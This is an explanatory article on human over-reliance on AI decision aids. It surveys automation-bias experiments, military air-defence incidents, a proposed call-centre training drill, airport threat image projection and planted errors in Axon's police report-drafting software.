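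Article 26 requires employers to ensure that the people who oversee a high-risk system have authority and support, as well as competence and training. Authority and support could matter more than training for someone like the nurse in Nevada, who had to defy the nurse in charge over a sepsis alert. According to Agent Liability EU, a website about legal responsibility for AI, employers can't meet this duty without first ensuring basic AI literacy. That may be true, but an AI-literate worker still can't provide much oversight if they have ten seconds per alert or need a manager's permission to overrule one.

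The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits and systems that assess emergency calls or set dispatch priorities. A shop's tool for drafting replies about refunds would not normally count. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, explains that the Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

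For now, European employers have to support AI literacy, while the more demanding rules on oversight are at least a year away. A short general course is the cheapest way to show that they have done something. If staff time costs $24 an hour, a 30-minute course for 100 agents costs $1,200 in wages, and a 20-hour course costs $48,000. To find out whether either course is worth the money, an employer could train half of the agents a month before the rest and compare how often each group sends customers a wrong suggestion or rejects a right one.

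## Operators trained with an aid that fails

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether experiencing an aid's failures in training helps people more than hearing about them. They used a simulated spacecraft whose life-support system normally kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range automatically. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, a red light came on, a timer started and an automated aid diagnosed the fault.

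The operator could accept the aid's diagnosis immediately or first check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until the operator clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer recorded which readings the operator had looked at. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that checking a diagnosis usually took two to four readings. Operators also had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. These tasks competed with checking for their attention, much as a caller, a search box and notes do in a call centre.

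Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this simulation in a 2008 experiment with 24 participants. Some trainees were only told that the aid could fail, while others saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers measured complacency by the percentage of necessary readings that an operator opened before accepting a diagnosis.

Trainees who had experienced the aid failing checked significantly more thoroughly, though some complacency remained. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of all participants followed the aid when it later gave a wrong diagnosis. Those participants had generally checked less on earlier faults.

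The experiment shows that failure exposure reduced complacency, but it was too small to show whether the exposure also kept people from following wrong advice. Only five of the 24 participants (21%) followed the wrong advice. Even if four of those five had been in one of two equal groups, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

### Practice with a different failure

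*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* describes a second experiment from the same year, in which Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students with an aid that sometimes failed to raise an alarm. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training. The experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected the faults, so that they would notice the misses.

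The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Only warned | Warned and trained with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

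Practice greatly reduced omission errors the first time the alarm failed. By the second failure, the students who had only received a warning had nearly caught up, presumably because they had learned from the first miss. In this simulation, a missed fault soon became obvious because the readings went far out of range. A caseworker who overlooks a deadline because the software didn't flag it may never find out, and so may never learn the same lesson on the job.

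The practice did not make students check diagnoses more carefully. Both groups opened about 60% of the necessary readings during the first nine faults, and 74% of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. By then, everyone had seen the aid miss two faults in the test, so responses to the final error aren't a clean comparison of trained and untrained people. Still, experience with missed alarms gave little protection against a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover failures of each function an aid performs.

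A 2016 experiment on another simulated plant supports the same conclusion. In it, 45 people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, prone to misdiagnosing faults or prone to missing them. A week later, those who had trained with the aid that missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

A single call-centre tool may draft a reply, select a refund rule and flag customers who need urgent help. An agent who has practised catching wrong refund rules may still assume that an unflagged customer can wait.

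### The effect of one early failure

The best evidence that experiencing failures reduces commission errors comes from a larger experiment where the failure occurred during work instead of training. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 engineering students learned to diagnose the simulated spacecraft's faults by hand, then supervised it. The researchers warned everyone to cross-check every diagnosis. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one.

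| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The overall difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049 on an exact test, which suits such small numbers better than the test the researchers used). Nearly all the benefit came after a short run of correct diagnoses. After 20 correct diagnoses, the numbers were almost equal. This might mean that the protection fades, but a difference of one or two people could easily be chance.

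The effect on checking lasted longer. Over a two-hour session, students who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer to decide. Most students were already checking carefully, perhaps because of the warning, so seeing a failure could improve their checking only a little.

Students could click on the right readings without checking the diagnosis properly. Of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened everything they needed to recognize the mistake. Four of those five seem to have had little or no awareness of what they saw. Agents who are made to open the refund rules before sending a reply could likewise click on the page without taking in what it says.

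*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that Manzey co-wrote, concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. The results above don't necessarily contradict this, since two students still followed the wrong diagnosis after exposure to failures. But an employer may find a reduction in the bias worth paying for.

### What a briefing can do

In all these experiments except the one from 2016, the people who didn't experience failures received a short warning. The results therefore don't show that practice is better than a good explanation. An American experiment tested a fuller briefing, and it worked for one of the two kinds of error.

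Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports on 144 students who performed a simplified flight task, alone or in pairs. They tracked a target, watched gauges and followed a map while an automated aid told them when to act. The aid gave six wrong instructions and missed six events. The students knew that the gauges and map on the same screen were always accurate.

Some students heard only that they could verify the aid's instructions, while others heard that they had to. A third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

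| Instructions | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, and here is how people go wrong | 2.59 |

The briefing reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. Being told to verify, having a partner, and seeing the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not significantly reduce them. None of these measures reduced omission errors. The published version of the study, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), also concludes that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

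A wrong instruction may remind people of the briefing, but an event the aid misses gives them no such cue. In Berlin, practice with missed alarms reduced omission errors, at least at first. A short explanation may therefore help with suggestions on the screen, while people need practice to look for events it leaves out. This is only a hypothesis, because the two tasks were different.

The briefing covered the worker's own tendency to follow the aid, whereas an AI literacy course mainly covers the technology. Knowing that an aid makes mistakes may not help much by itself. In a separate experiment in the same report, students underestimated how often the aid's instructions were right, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed an average of 3.9 of its 6 wrong instructions.

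The evidence on briefings comes from students, not professional crews. Skitka mentions a parallel study with pilots in which automation bias remained a problem for two-person crews. The students were tested shortly after the briefing, so the study can't show whether the benefit would last. It also measured only omission and commission errors, so it can't show whether the briefing made people ignore correct instructions as well.

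### Teaching where a particular AI errs

A briefing can also describe the weaknesses of a specific tool. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested a way to automate this. An algorithm finds groups of similar cases in which people should rely on the AI more or less than they otherwise would. A language model describes each group in a written rule, and people learn the rules before they start work. For a refund tool, such a rule might be "Check the return period yourself if the item was on sale."

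People who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, got about 75% right whether or not they had received the lessons. Those who had received the lessons answered slightly faster.

The paper suggests that the lessons didn't help because the AI was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and because it explained its answers. When an AI is that much better, following it is usually right, so rules about exceptions can improve accuracy only a little. The lessons had more room to help in another task, finding traffic lights in images. People and the AI were each right about 79% of the time on their own, but people who used the AI without lessons were right only 77% of the time, so they evidently weren't combining the AI's strengths with their own.

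### Evidence with current AI

No published trial appears to have compared scenario-based training on AI errors with a general AI literacy course among nurses, call-centre agents, caseworkers or other frontline workers. None seems to have tested such training under a deadline either. The case for scenario-based training therefore depends largely on old simulations with students.

In the 2025 and 2026 research with newer AI, neither the French school workshop nor the Lahore trials compared practice on AI errors with explanation alone.

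Recent research on professionals is also limited. In *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*, van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues (2024) trained 45 general aviation pilots to diagnose autopilot failures in a flight simulator. Some pilots knew about the failures in advance and had full guidance, while others had to work them out with little or no help. The experiment compared ways of practising and was designed to test whether pilots understood the autopilot, not whether they would follow its mistakes.

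A large call centre could run the missing trial without much difficulty. Suppose agents accept 40% of wrong suggestions after a general course and 30% after scenario-based training. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 360 wrong suggestions in each group, or 90 agents who each see four. The trial would need somewhat more agents than that, because each agent's answers tend to be similar. All agents should take the same timed test, with cases they haven't practised, and take it again several months later.

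### Patriot and Aegis crews

Military experience suggests that practice can also make over-reliance worse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two similar air-defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles, help classify them as friendly or hostile, and can fire automatically unless a person intervenes.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said the training emphasized "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was not in fully automatic mode, and a person had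 approved the attack on a misidentified target.

The Navy gave people a larger role. On Aegis, several qualified sailors helped identify each target, and they could do so manually even when the system was running automatically. The Navy's training material warned that the equipment that distinguishes friend from foe could malfunction.

Yet in 1988 the crew of an Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that the system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, disregarded this information and reported a descending military aircraft.

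These incidents can't show which service trained its crews better. The systems protected different things, the attacks took place in different wars, and the Navy assigned more people to each decision. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures. Even the evidence about training is incomplete, because the Navy manual Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident. A few disasters also show little about how often crews made the right decision.

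The comparison suggests two problems to look for in a drill. Trainees practise agreeing with the machine if the drill rewards only speed and the machine is always right. A drill that teaches only distrust may lead them to disregard a correct answer in an emergency.

The 1991 manual also covers cases where there isn't time to check. Crews were supposed to send aircraft to investigate an unidentified contact, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get the correct signal. Service workers also need a fallback, though theirs can usually be much safer. For example, an agent who can't check a refund rule in time might promise to confirm the answer within an hour.

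### A drill for a call centre

The following drill is invented, and nobody has tested it. It is for agents who answer refund questions with an AI tool that drafts replies. Each agent has ten minutes of working time to handle 20 cases, four of which come with a wrong draft.

| Case | The customer's problem | What is wrong with the suggestion | How the agent can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A kettle arrived broken | It offers to speed up delivery | Compare it with the customer's message |
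| 9 | Sale shoes don't fit after 20 days | It allows 30 days, but sale items have 14 | Open the refund rules |
| 13 | A phone charger started smoking | It offers a refund but omits the required safety report | Notice what is missing |
| 20 | The customer opened some headphones but doesn't want them | It refuses a refund under a rule that changed last month | Open the current rules |

The cases include different kinds of error because practice with one kind may not protect against another. Case 13 tests for an omission error, a kind that Skitka's briefing did not reduce. In case 20, the error is a wrongly refused refund, which harms the customer. It is included so that agents don't learn to expect every mistake to be too generous.

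The errors should come at different points each time the drill is run. The last error here follows six correct suggestions, because agents need to practise catching a mistake after the tool has been working well. At a more realistic error rate of 5%, agents would see only one wrong suggestion in 20 cases, too few to practise on. The trainer should explain that the tool is wrong more often in the drill than in real use, or agents may become too suspicious of it.

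Some of the 16 right suggestions should look wrong. For example, a suggestion to approve a late return might be correct because the shop had extended the deadline over a holiday. Benefits caseworkers missed many correct answers by rejecting good advice, and a drill in which every surprising suggestion is wrong would encourage that.

Before the drill, agents should learn the refund rules and pass a short test without the AI. Students in the simulated spacecraft learned to diagnose faults by hand before they used the aid. Without that knowledge, an agent who doubts a suggestion can only guess at a better answer. The trainer should also explain how people come to over-rely on AI and where this tool tends to fail, since a briefing is easy to give and may help with commission errors.

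The time limit forces agents to choose which cases to check. If reading a case and replying takes 15 seconds, 20 cases take five minutes, which leaves time for ten 30-second checks in the other five. Opening the rules reveals the error in two cases, 9 and 20, and an agent who checks ten cases at random will on average catch one of them. Suppose six cases involve sale items or recently changed rules, and the agent knows the tool is less reliable on both. The agent can check those six in three minutes and find both errors.

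The clock covers the whole set of cases rather than each one, so that the pressure resembles that of a queue. It pauses after each case while the agent sees the right answer and the evidence for it. Immediate feedback matters because people can easily miss their own mistakes. The caseworkers in Los Angeles, who apparently received no feedback during their test, couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones.

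### Scoring both kinds of mistake

The drill separately scores how many wrong suggestions an agent accepts and how many right ones the agent rejects. A single accuracy score would not distinguish between these errors, as these four imaginary agents show.

| Agent | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 4 | Right suggestions rejected, out of 16 | Cases handled correctly, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
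| Accepts everything | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Trusting | 3 | 0 | 17 |
| Suspicious | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 16 | 4 |

The trusting agent and the suspicious agent are equally accurate but need different training. The trusting agent should practise finding errors. The suspicious agent should review the two correct suggestions and find out why they seemed wrong.

If these agents behaved the same way with a real tool that is wrong 5% of the time, the trusting agent would accept about four wrong suggestions in every 100 and reject no right ones. The suspicious agent would accept about one wrong suggestion but reject about 12 right ones. Replacing a rejected suggestion with an equally good reply takes less than a minute, but if the suspicious agent gives customers wrong answers instead, that agent would harm more customers than the trusting one.

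A rejection should therefore count as wrong only if the agent's final answer is worse than the suggestion. Agents do well if they open the rules, find that the suggestion is right and send it, or if they rewrite it in their own words. The score should depend on the answer, not on whether the agent opened the rules, because people can look at the right information without taking it in.

Four wrong suggestions are enough for practice but too few to judge one person. An agent who catches 70% of errors on average would catch all four about 24% of the time and two or fewer about 35% of the time, so a ranking of agents based on one drill would mostly reflect luck. Across 100 agents, the drill provides 400 responses to wrong suggestions, enough to show fairly well which errors the team tends to miss.

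### What could go wrong

The drill can include only known errors. An update to the tool may remove some of them and introduce others, and agents who have learned to watch for sale items may then check the wrong cases. The employer could collect new errors from complaints and samples of old chats, but complaints will miss wrong answers that customers believed. Changing the cases regularly also prevents agents from memorizing the answers.

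The benefit may fade as agents go back to a tool that is usually right. In the 2016 experiment, trust in the aid varied with the kind of training, but these differences disappeared during a three-hour test a week later. None of the failure-exposure experiments described here tested people after more than a week, so there is no good evidence on how often agents would need to repeat the drill. Inserting errors into live work could show when agents have begun to check less, and might also remind them to check.

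Seeing an aid fail can also reduce trust in its good advice. Among the students who worked with the simulated spacecraft for two hours, one early wrong diagnosis sharply reduced trust. Trust recovered slowly while the aid gave correct diagnoses, but stayed below that of students who hadn't seen a failure. Some of that caution was sensible, since the aid had made a mistake. The caution led to slightly more checking without a significant delay, which is a good result if people then accept the diagnoses that pass the check. But Bahner and colleagues didn't report how often people rejected correct diagnoses, so the older research gives little idea of how much under-reliance such training might cause.

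The cost per person depends mainly on how many people can use the same cases. With 20 seconds of feedback per case, the drill takes about 17 minutes. At $24 an hour, that is $680 in wages for 100 agents. Preparing 20 cases adds $480 if two experienced colleagues each spend half an hour per case writing it and agreeing on the right answer. The total of $1,160 is about the same as the wages for putting the same agents through a 30-minute course. A shop with ten agents would pay $548, or nearly five times as much per person.

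Repeating the drill every month with new cases would cost the larger call centre about $14,000 a year. If a wrong answer costs a customer $50, the drill would need to prevent about 280 wrong answers a year to justify that expense, or fewer than three per agent. That is a modest target for agents who each handle 60 cases a shift, provided the improvement carries over to real customers.

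## Planted errors in baggage screening and police report writing

Unlike a drill, which shows what workers can do when they know it is a test, planted errors can show whether they still check on an ordinary shift. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, offers a version of this in software that drafts police reports.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

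Many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb at a random position in the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener searches the image as usual and either clears the bag or raises an alarm.

A screener who raises the alarm on a fictional weapon sees a message that it was fictional. One who doesn't respond within a set time sees a message that they missed it. A screener who raises the alarm on a bag with no fictional weapon sees a message saying so, and knows to look for a real one. Missing a fictional weapon endangers nobody, because it was never in the bag.

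Managers can use the recorded responses to monitor quality and assess individual screeners. *Threat image projection system*, a patent for one such system, also proposes using it to train new staff, keep experienced staff in practice and show them newly discovered kinds of contraband. Britain regulates the supply of these images for cabin baggage, and the defence company QinetiQ has supported that work for over 20 years, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

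An individual screener's miss rate is imprecise unless it is based on many images. If a screener misses 3 of 10 fictional weapons, the 95% confidence interval for their true miss rate runs from about 7% to 65%. With 30 misses out of 100, it runs from about 21% to 40%. The images also vary a lot in difficulty, so a screener with a poor score may just have been shown harder ones.

### Why people miss rare targets

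Airports use the system partly to counter the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when targets appeared in, for example, 2% of images rather than 50%. When targets were rare, people also raised fewer false alarms and declared images clear more quickly. Eye tracking showed that they looked at fewer of the objects in each image.

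A drop in both correct and false alarms when targets are rare suggests that people are demanding stronger evidence before they report one. *XRIndex*, a paper about a test of X-ray search ability, cites research in which rarity changed people's speed and their willingness to report a threat, but not their ability to tell threats from harmless objects.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a screener's impression of each bag works like a suspicion score. Scores average 0 for harmless bags and 2.5 for bags with weapons, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Of every 1,000 bags, 20 contain a weapon. The screener raises an alarm when a bag's score is above a threshold.

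| Threshold for an alarm | Weapons missed | Harmless bags stopped | Total mistakes per 1,000 bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 11% | 11% | 106 |
| 2.00 | 31% | 2% | 28 |

With the higher threshold, the screener makes only about a quarter as many mistakes overall but misses about three times as many weapons. Choosing it would make sense for someone who just wanted to be right as often as possible, but it is a bad choice at an airport, where missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag.

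A call-centre agent with a reliable AI tool may change in the same way. When errors are rarer, each check is less rewarding, and the agent may also need stronger doubts before acting on them.

### Better detection or just a measurement?

Fictional weapons make targets more common and give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* suggests the feedback could improve detection by motivating screeners. This is plausible, but the paper relies on research about feedback in general, which doesn't establish that screeners find more real weapons.

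Real weapons turn up too rarely to provide much evidence of whether projecting fictional ones onto X-ray images improves detection. Better scores on the fictional weapons could mean that screeners are searching more carefully, or that they have learned to recognize the stored images, which don't always look realistic. An airport could test this by sending staff through checkpoints with dummy weapons and comparing screeners who work with and without projection. For now, the case for using projected images to measure attention is stronger than the case that they improve the detection of real threats.

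The number of planted images may also be too small to reverse the low-prevalence effect. Adding a fictional weapon to one bag in 50 would raise prevalence to only 2%, which counts as low in the experiments. If planted images made screeners readier to raise an alarm, the screeners would also stop more harmless bags. In the example, screeners who returned to the lower threshold would catch about four more weapons and stop about 81 more harmless bags for every 1,000 bags screened.

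### Squirrels in police reports

Axon's Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a language model to turn it into a first-person report. It leaves bracketed gaps for details that nobody said aloud. The officer edits the draft, then types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it in detail and believe it is accurate.

Departments can also turn on a setting that inserts obvious errors into the draft. In one sample sentence from Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), an international spy network turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. In another, a game of rock-paper-scissors decides a suspect's fate. The errors appear only after officers move the draft into the report, so reading the preview isn't enough to catch them. Officers can't submit the report or copy the draft until they have removed all the errors.

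Screeners don't know which bags contain a fictional weapon, but officers who use this setting know that every draft contains ridiculous errors. Airports can also see which fictional weapons a screener missed. The audit events listed in Axon's guide include requests for drafts and signed statements, but not how long an officer took to find the inserted errors or how often the software refused a report. The setting therefore makes it harder to file an unread report, but gives a department little information about how carefully its officers read.

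A separate setting requires or recommends that officers change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. Removing the inserted errors doesn't count towards the total, but moving words around does. At the 10% level, an officer with an accurate 400-word draft would have to change 40 words that didn't need changing, and could do it by rearranging a few sentences without checking any facts.

### Whether departments use the setting

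Axon's chief executive said most agencies "wouldn't use it", according to Stanley (2024) in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union. There appears to be no public count of the departments that have turned it on.

Two neighbouring agencies in Utah made different choices. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that the Summit County Sheriff's Office used the setting in a 90-day trial with six deputies. Sergeant Skyler Talbot said it forced deputies to read and correct the drafts, which made the time savings less impressive. Because he considered the setting necessary, the office decided Draft One wasn't worth the money.

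Heber City's police tested Draft One with the planted-error setting off, and their chief, Parker Sever, did not know the setting existed. One of his sergeants said a report that would have taken an hour took eight minutes. By May 2026 the department was using AI to write reports, and Sever said they took about ten minutes instead of an hour, according to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026). The department had been leaning towards a cheaper rival to Draft One, so the later figure may describe a different product.

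These accounts suggest that some of the time saved comes from reading less, but they are impressions from two small trials. A randomized trial that Stanley cites found that officers in one department wrote reports no faster with AI.

Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) describes an investigation by the journalist Tekendra Parmar, who found that some departments had disabled another kind of safeguard, tools that indicate which reports AI wrote. His finding doesn't show how many departments also rejected the inserted errors.

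Axon's May 2026 revision of the guide still included the setting. That autumn, police departments in Michigan were using Draft One or considering it, according to the Daily Press article *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

### What is known about officers' editing

Little is known about how officers edit these drafts, partly because for a long time the software did not keep them. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group that examined public records and Axon's manuals, found that the original draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. Nobody could tell which parts of a report the officer had written or whether they had corrected anything. Axon also told a Colorado department that, on at least three occasions, a bug had let officers bypass safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

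Axon has since added an option to keep the original draft, which it planned to release in December 2025 in response to new laws. The option is off by default and doesn't save the officer's intermediate edits or the inserted errors, but a department that turns it on can compare the AI's draft with the final report. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a similar comparison that the company makes to improve its drafts.

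A department could measure over-reliance directly by having someone compare a sample of original drafts with the footage, list the errors and count how many remain in the final reports. Counting changes would not be enough, because an officer can rewrite half a draft and leave its one serious error untouched.

Another change in 2026 could make it harder for officers to catch errors. Axon introduced a permission that controls who can view the video behind a transcript, and it is off by default for new user roles. Unless an administrator turns it on, people in those roles can generate a draft but can't watch the footage. They can check the draft only against their memory and the transcript it came from, which may contain the same mistake.

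### Ridiculous errors and plausible ones

An officer who catches an absurd sentence planted in an AI-drafted report might still miss a plausible false one. Anyone skimming the report can spot a sentence about squirrels, even if they weren't at the scene. But to notice that the report attributes a threat to the wrong one of two brothers, the officer has to remember who made the threat or replay the recording.

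Draft One can block the errors it planted, but not those it made by accident. Sever described a report from another Utah department in which an officer turned into a frog, because the software had picked up a Harry Potter film playing in the background. The check for planted errors wouldn't stop that mistake if nobody noticed it. Officers who have removed all the planted errors may even feel reassured that the rest of the draft is right.

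Sever expects supervisors and records staff to catch faulty reports. They would probably notice a frog in a report, but they weren't at the scene, so they would need the footage to notice that a report had the wrong brother.

A defender of the setting could reply that an officer who hasn't read a draft can't catch any of its errors, plausible or not, and that the squirrels at least make the officer look through the text. That is a reasonable case for using them, as long as the department doesn't treat their removal as evidence that a report is accurate.

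Plausible planted errors would be a better test than absurd ones, but more dangerous. If a report reached court with a squirrel in it, the police would be embarrassed but everyone would recognize the mistake, whereas a wrong street name might go unnoticed. A plausible error could also do harm before the report left the station because, as Stanley points out, new information about an event can change a person's memory of it. An officer who read a false detail might later testify to it sincerely. Police could avoid that risk by planting plausible errors only in practice reports about staged incidents.

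### Planted errors in a call centre

Planting plausible errors is safer in service work, at least in text chat. For example, if an AI tool correctly suggests that sale shoes can be returned within 14 days, the employer's software could change this to 30, the same error as in the drill.

A missed planted error must never reach the customer. When the agent presses send, the software should hold the reply, show the agent the error and restore the correct suggestion. It should do this for any reply in that chat, because a filter that looks only for the planted words might miss the error if the agent rewrites "30 days" as "about a month". The customer would wait a few extra seconds.

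This protection doesn't work on phone calls, because an agent may read the error aloud to the customer before pressing anything. Planting errors is also too risky in emergency dispatch, where a false reassurance about a real patient could delay an ambulance. Call-takers and phone agents could practise on recorded calls instead.

The other common objection is that planted errors take time. In the call centre from the earlier examples, planting errors in 2% of cases would give each agent about 1.2 per 60-case shift, adding 18 seconds if each took an extra 15 seconds to resolve. Almost all the added time would come from the checking that planted errors encourage, which could take up to half an hour. Summit County's deputies likewise lost time mainly because they had to read their drafts, which they should have been doing anyway.

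Whether that half hour is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. At the earlier costs of 20 cents for a check and $50 for a wrong answer, a check that finds every error is worth making if the tool is wrong more than 0.4% of the time. If the tool is wrong less often than that, planted errors would lead agents to make checks that cost more than they save.

Missing a planted error also has to have consequences for the agent. In the earlier example, checking a tool that is wrong 1% of the time costs the agent 18 cents more per case than it gains. If another 2% of cases contain planted errors, the penalty for missing one would have to be equivalent to about $9 to make up the difference. The penalty could be a lost bonus or an awkward talk with a manager. But the experiments with higher stakes suggest that a penalty does little for people who can't recognize an error, so agents need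 to learn the rules first.

The results would be most useful when combined across the whole team. One hundred agents would see about 2,400 planted errors in 20 shifts. If half came in busy periods and agents missed about 30% overall, the employer could estimate the difference in miss rates between busy and quiet periods to within about four percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice because each agent's answers tend to be similar. Alibaba's published results leave open whether agents miss more errors in busy periods.

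As in the drill, the employer should also count how often agents reject correct suggestions, and tell agents roughly how many errors are planted so that they don't become too suspicious of the tool. Agents shouldn't know which shifts contain planted errors, or they may check the tool's suggestions only on those shifts.
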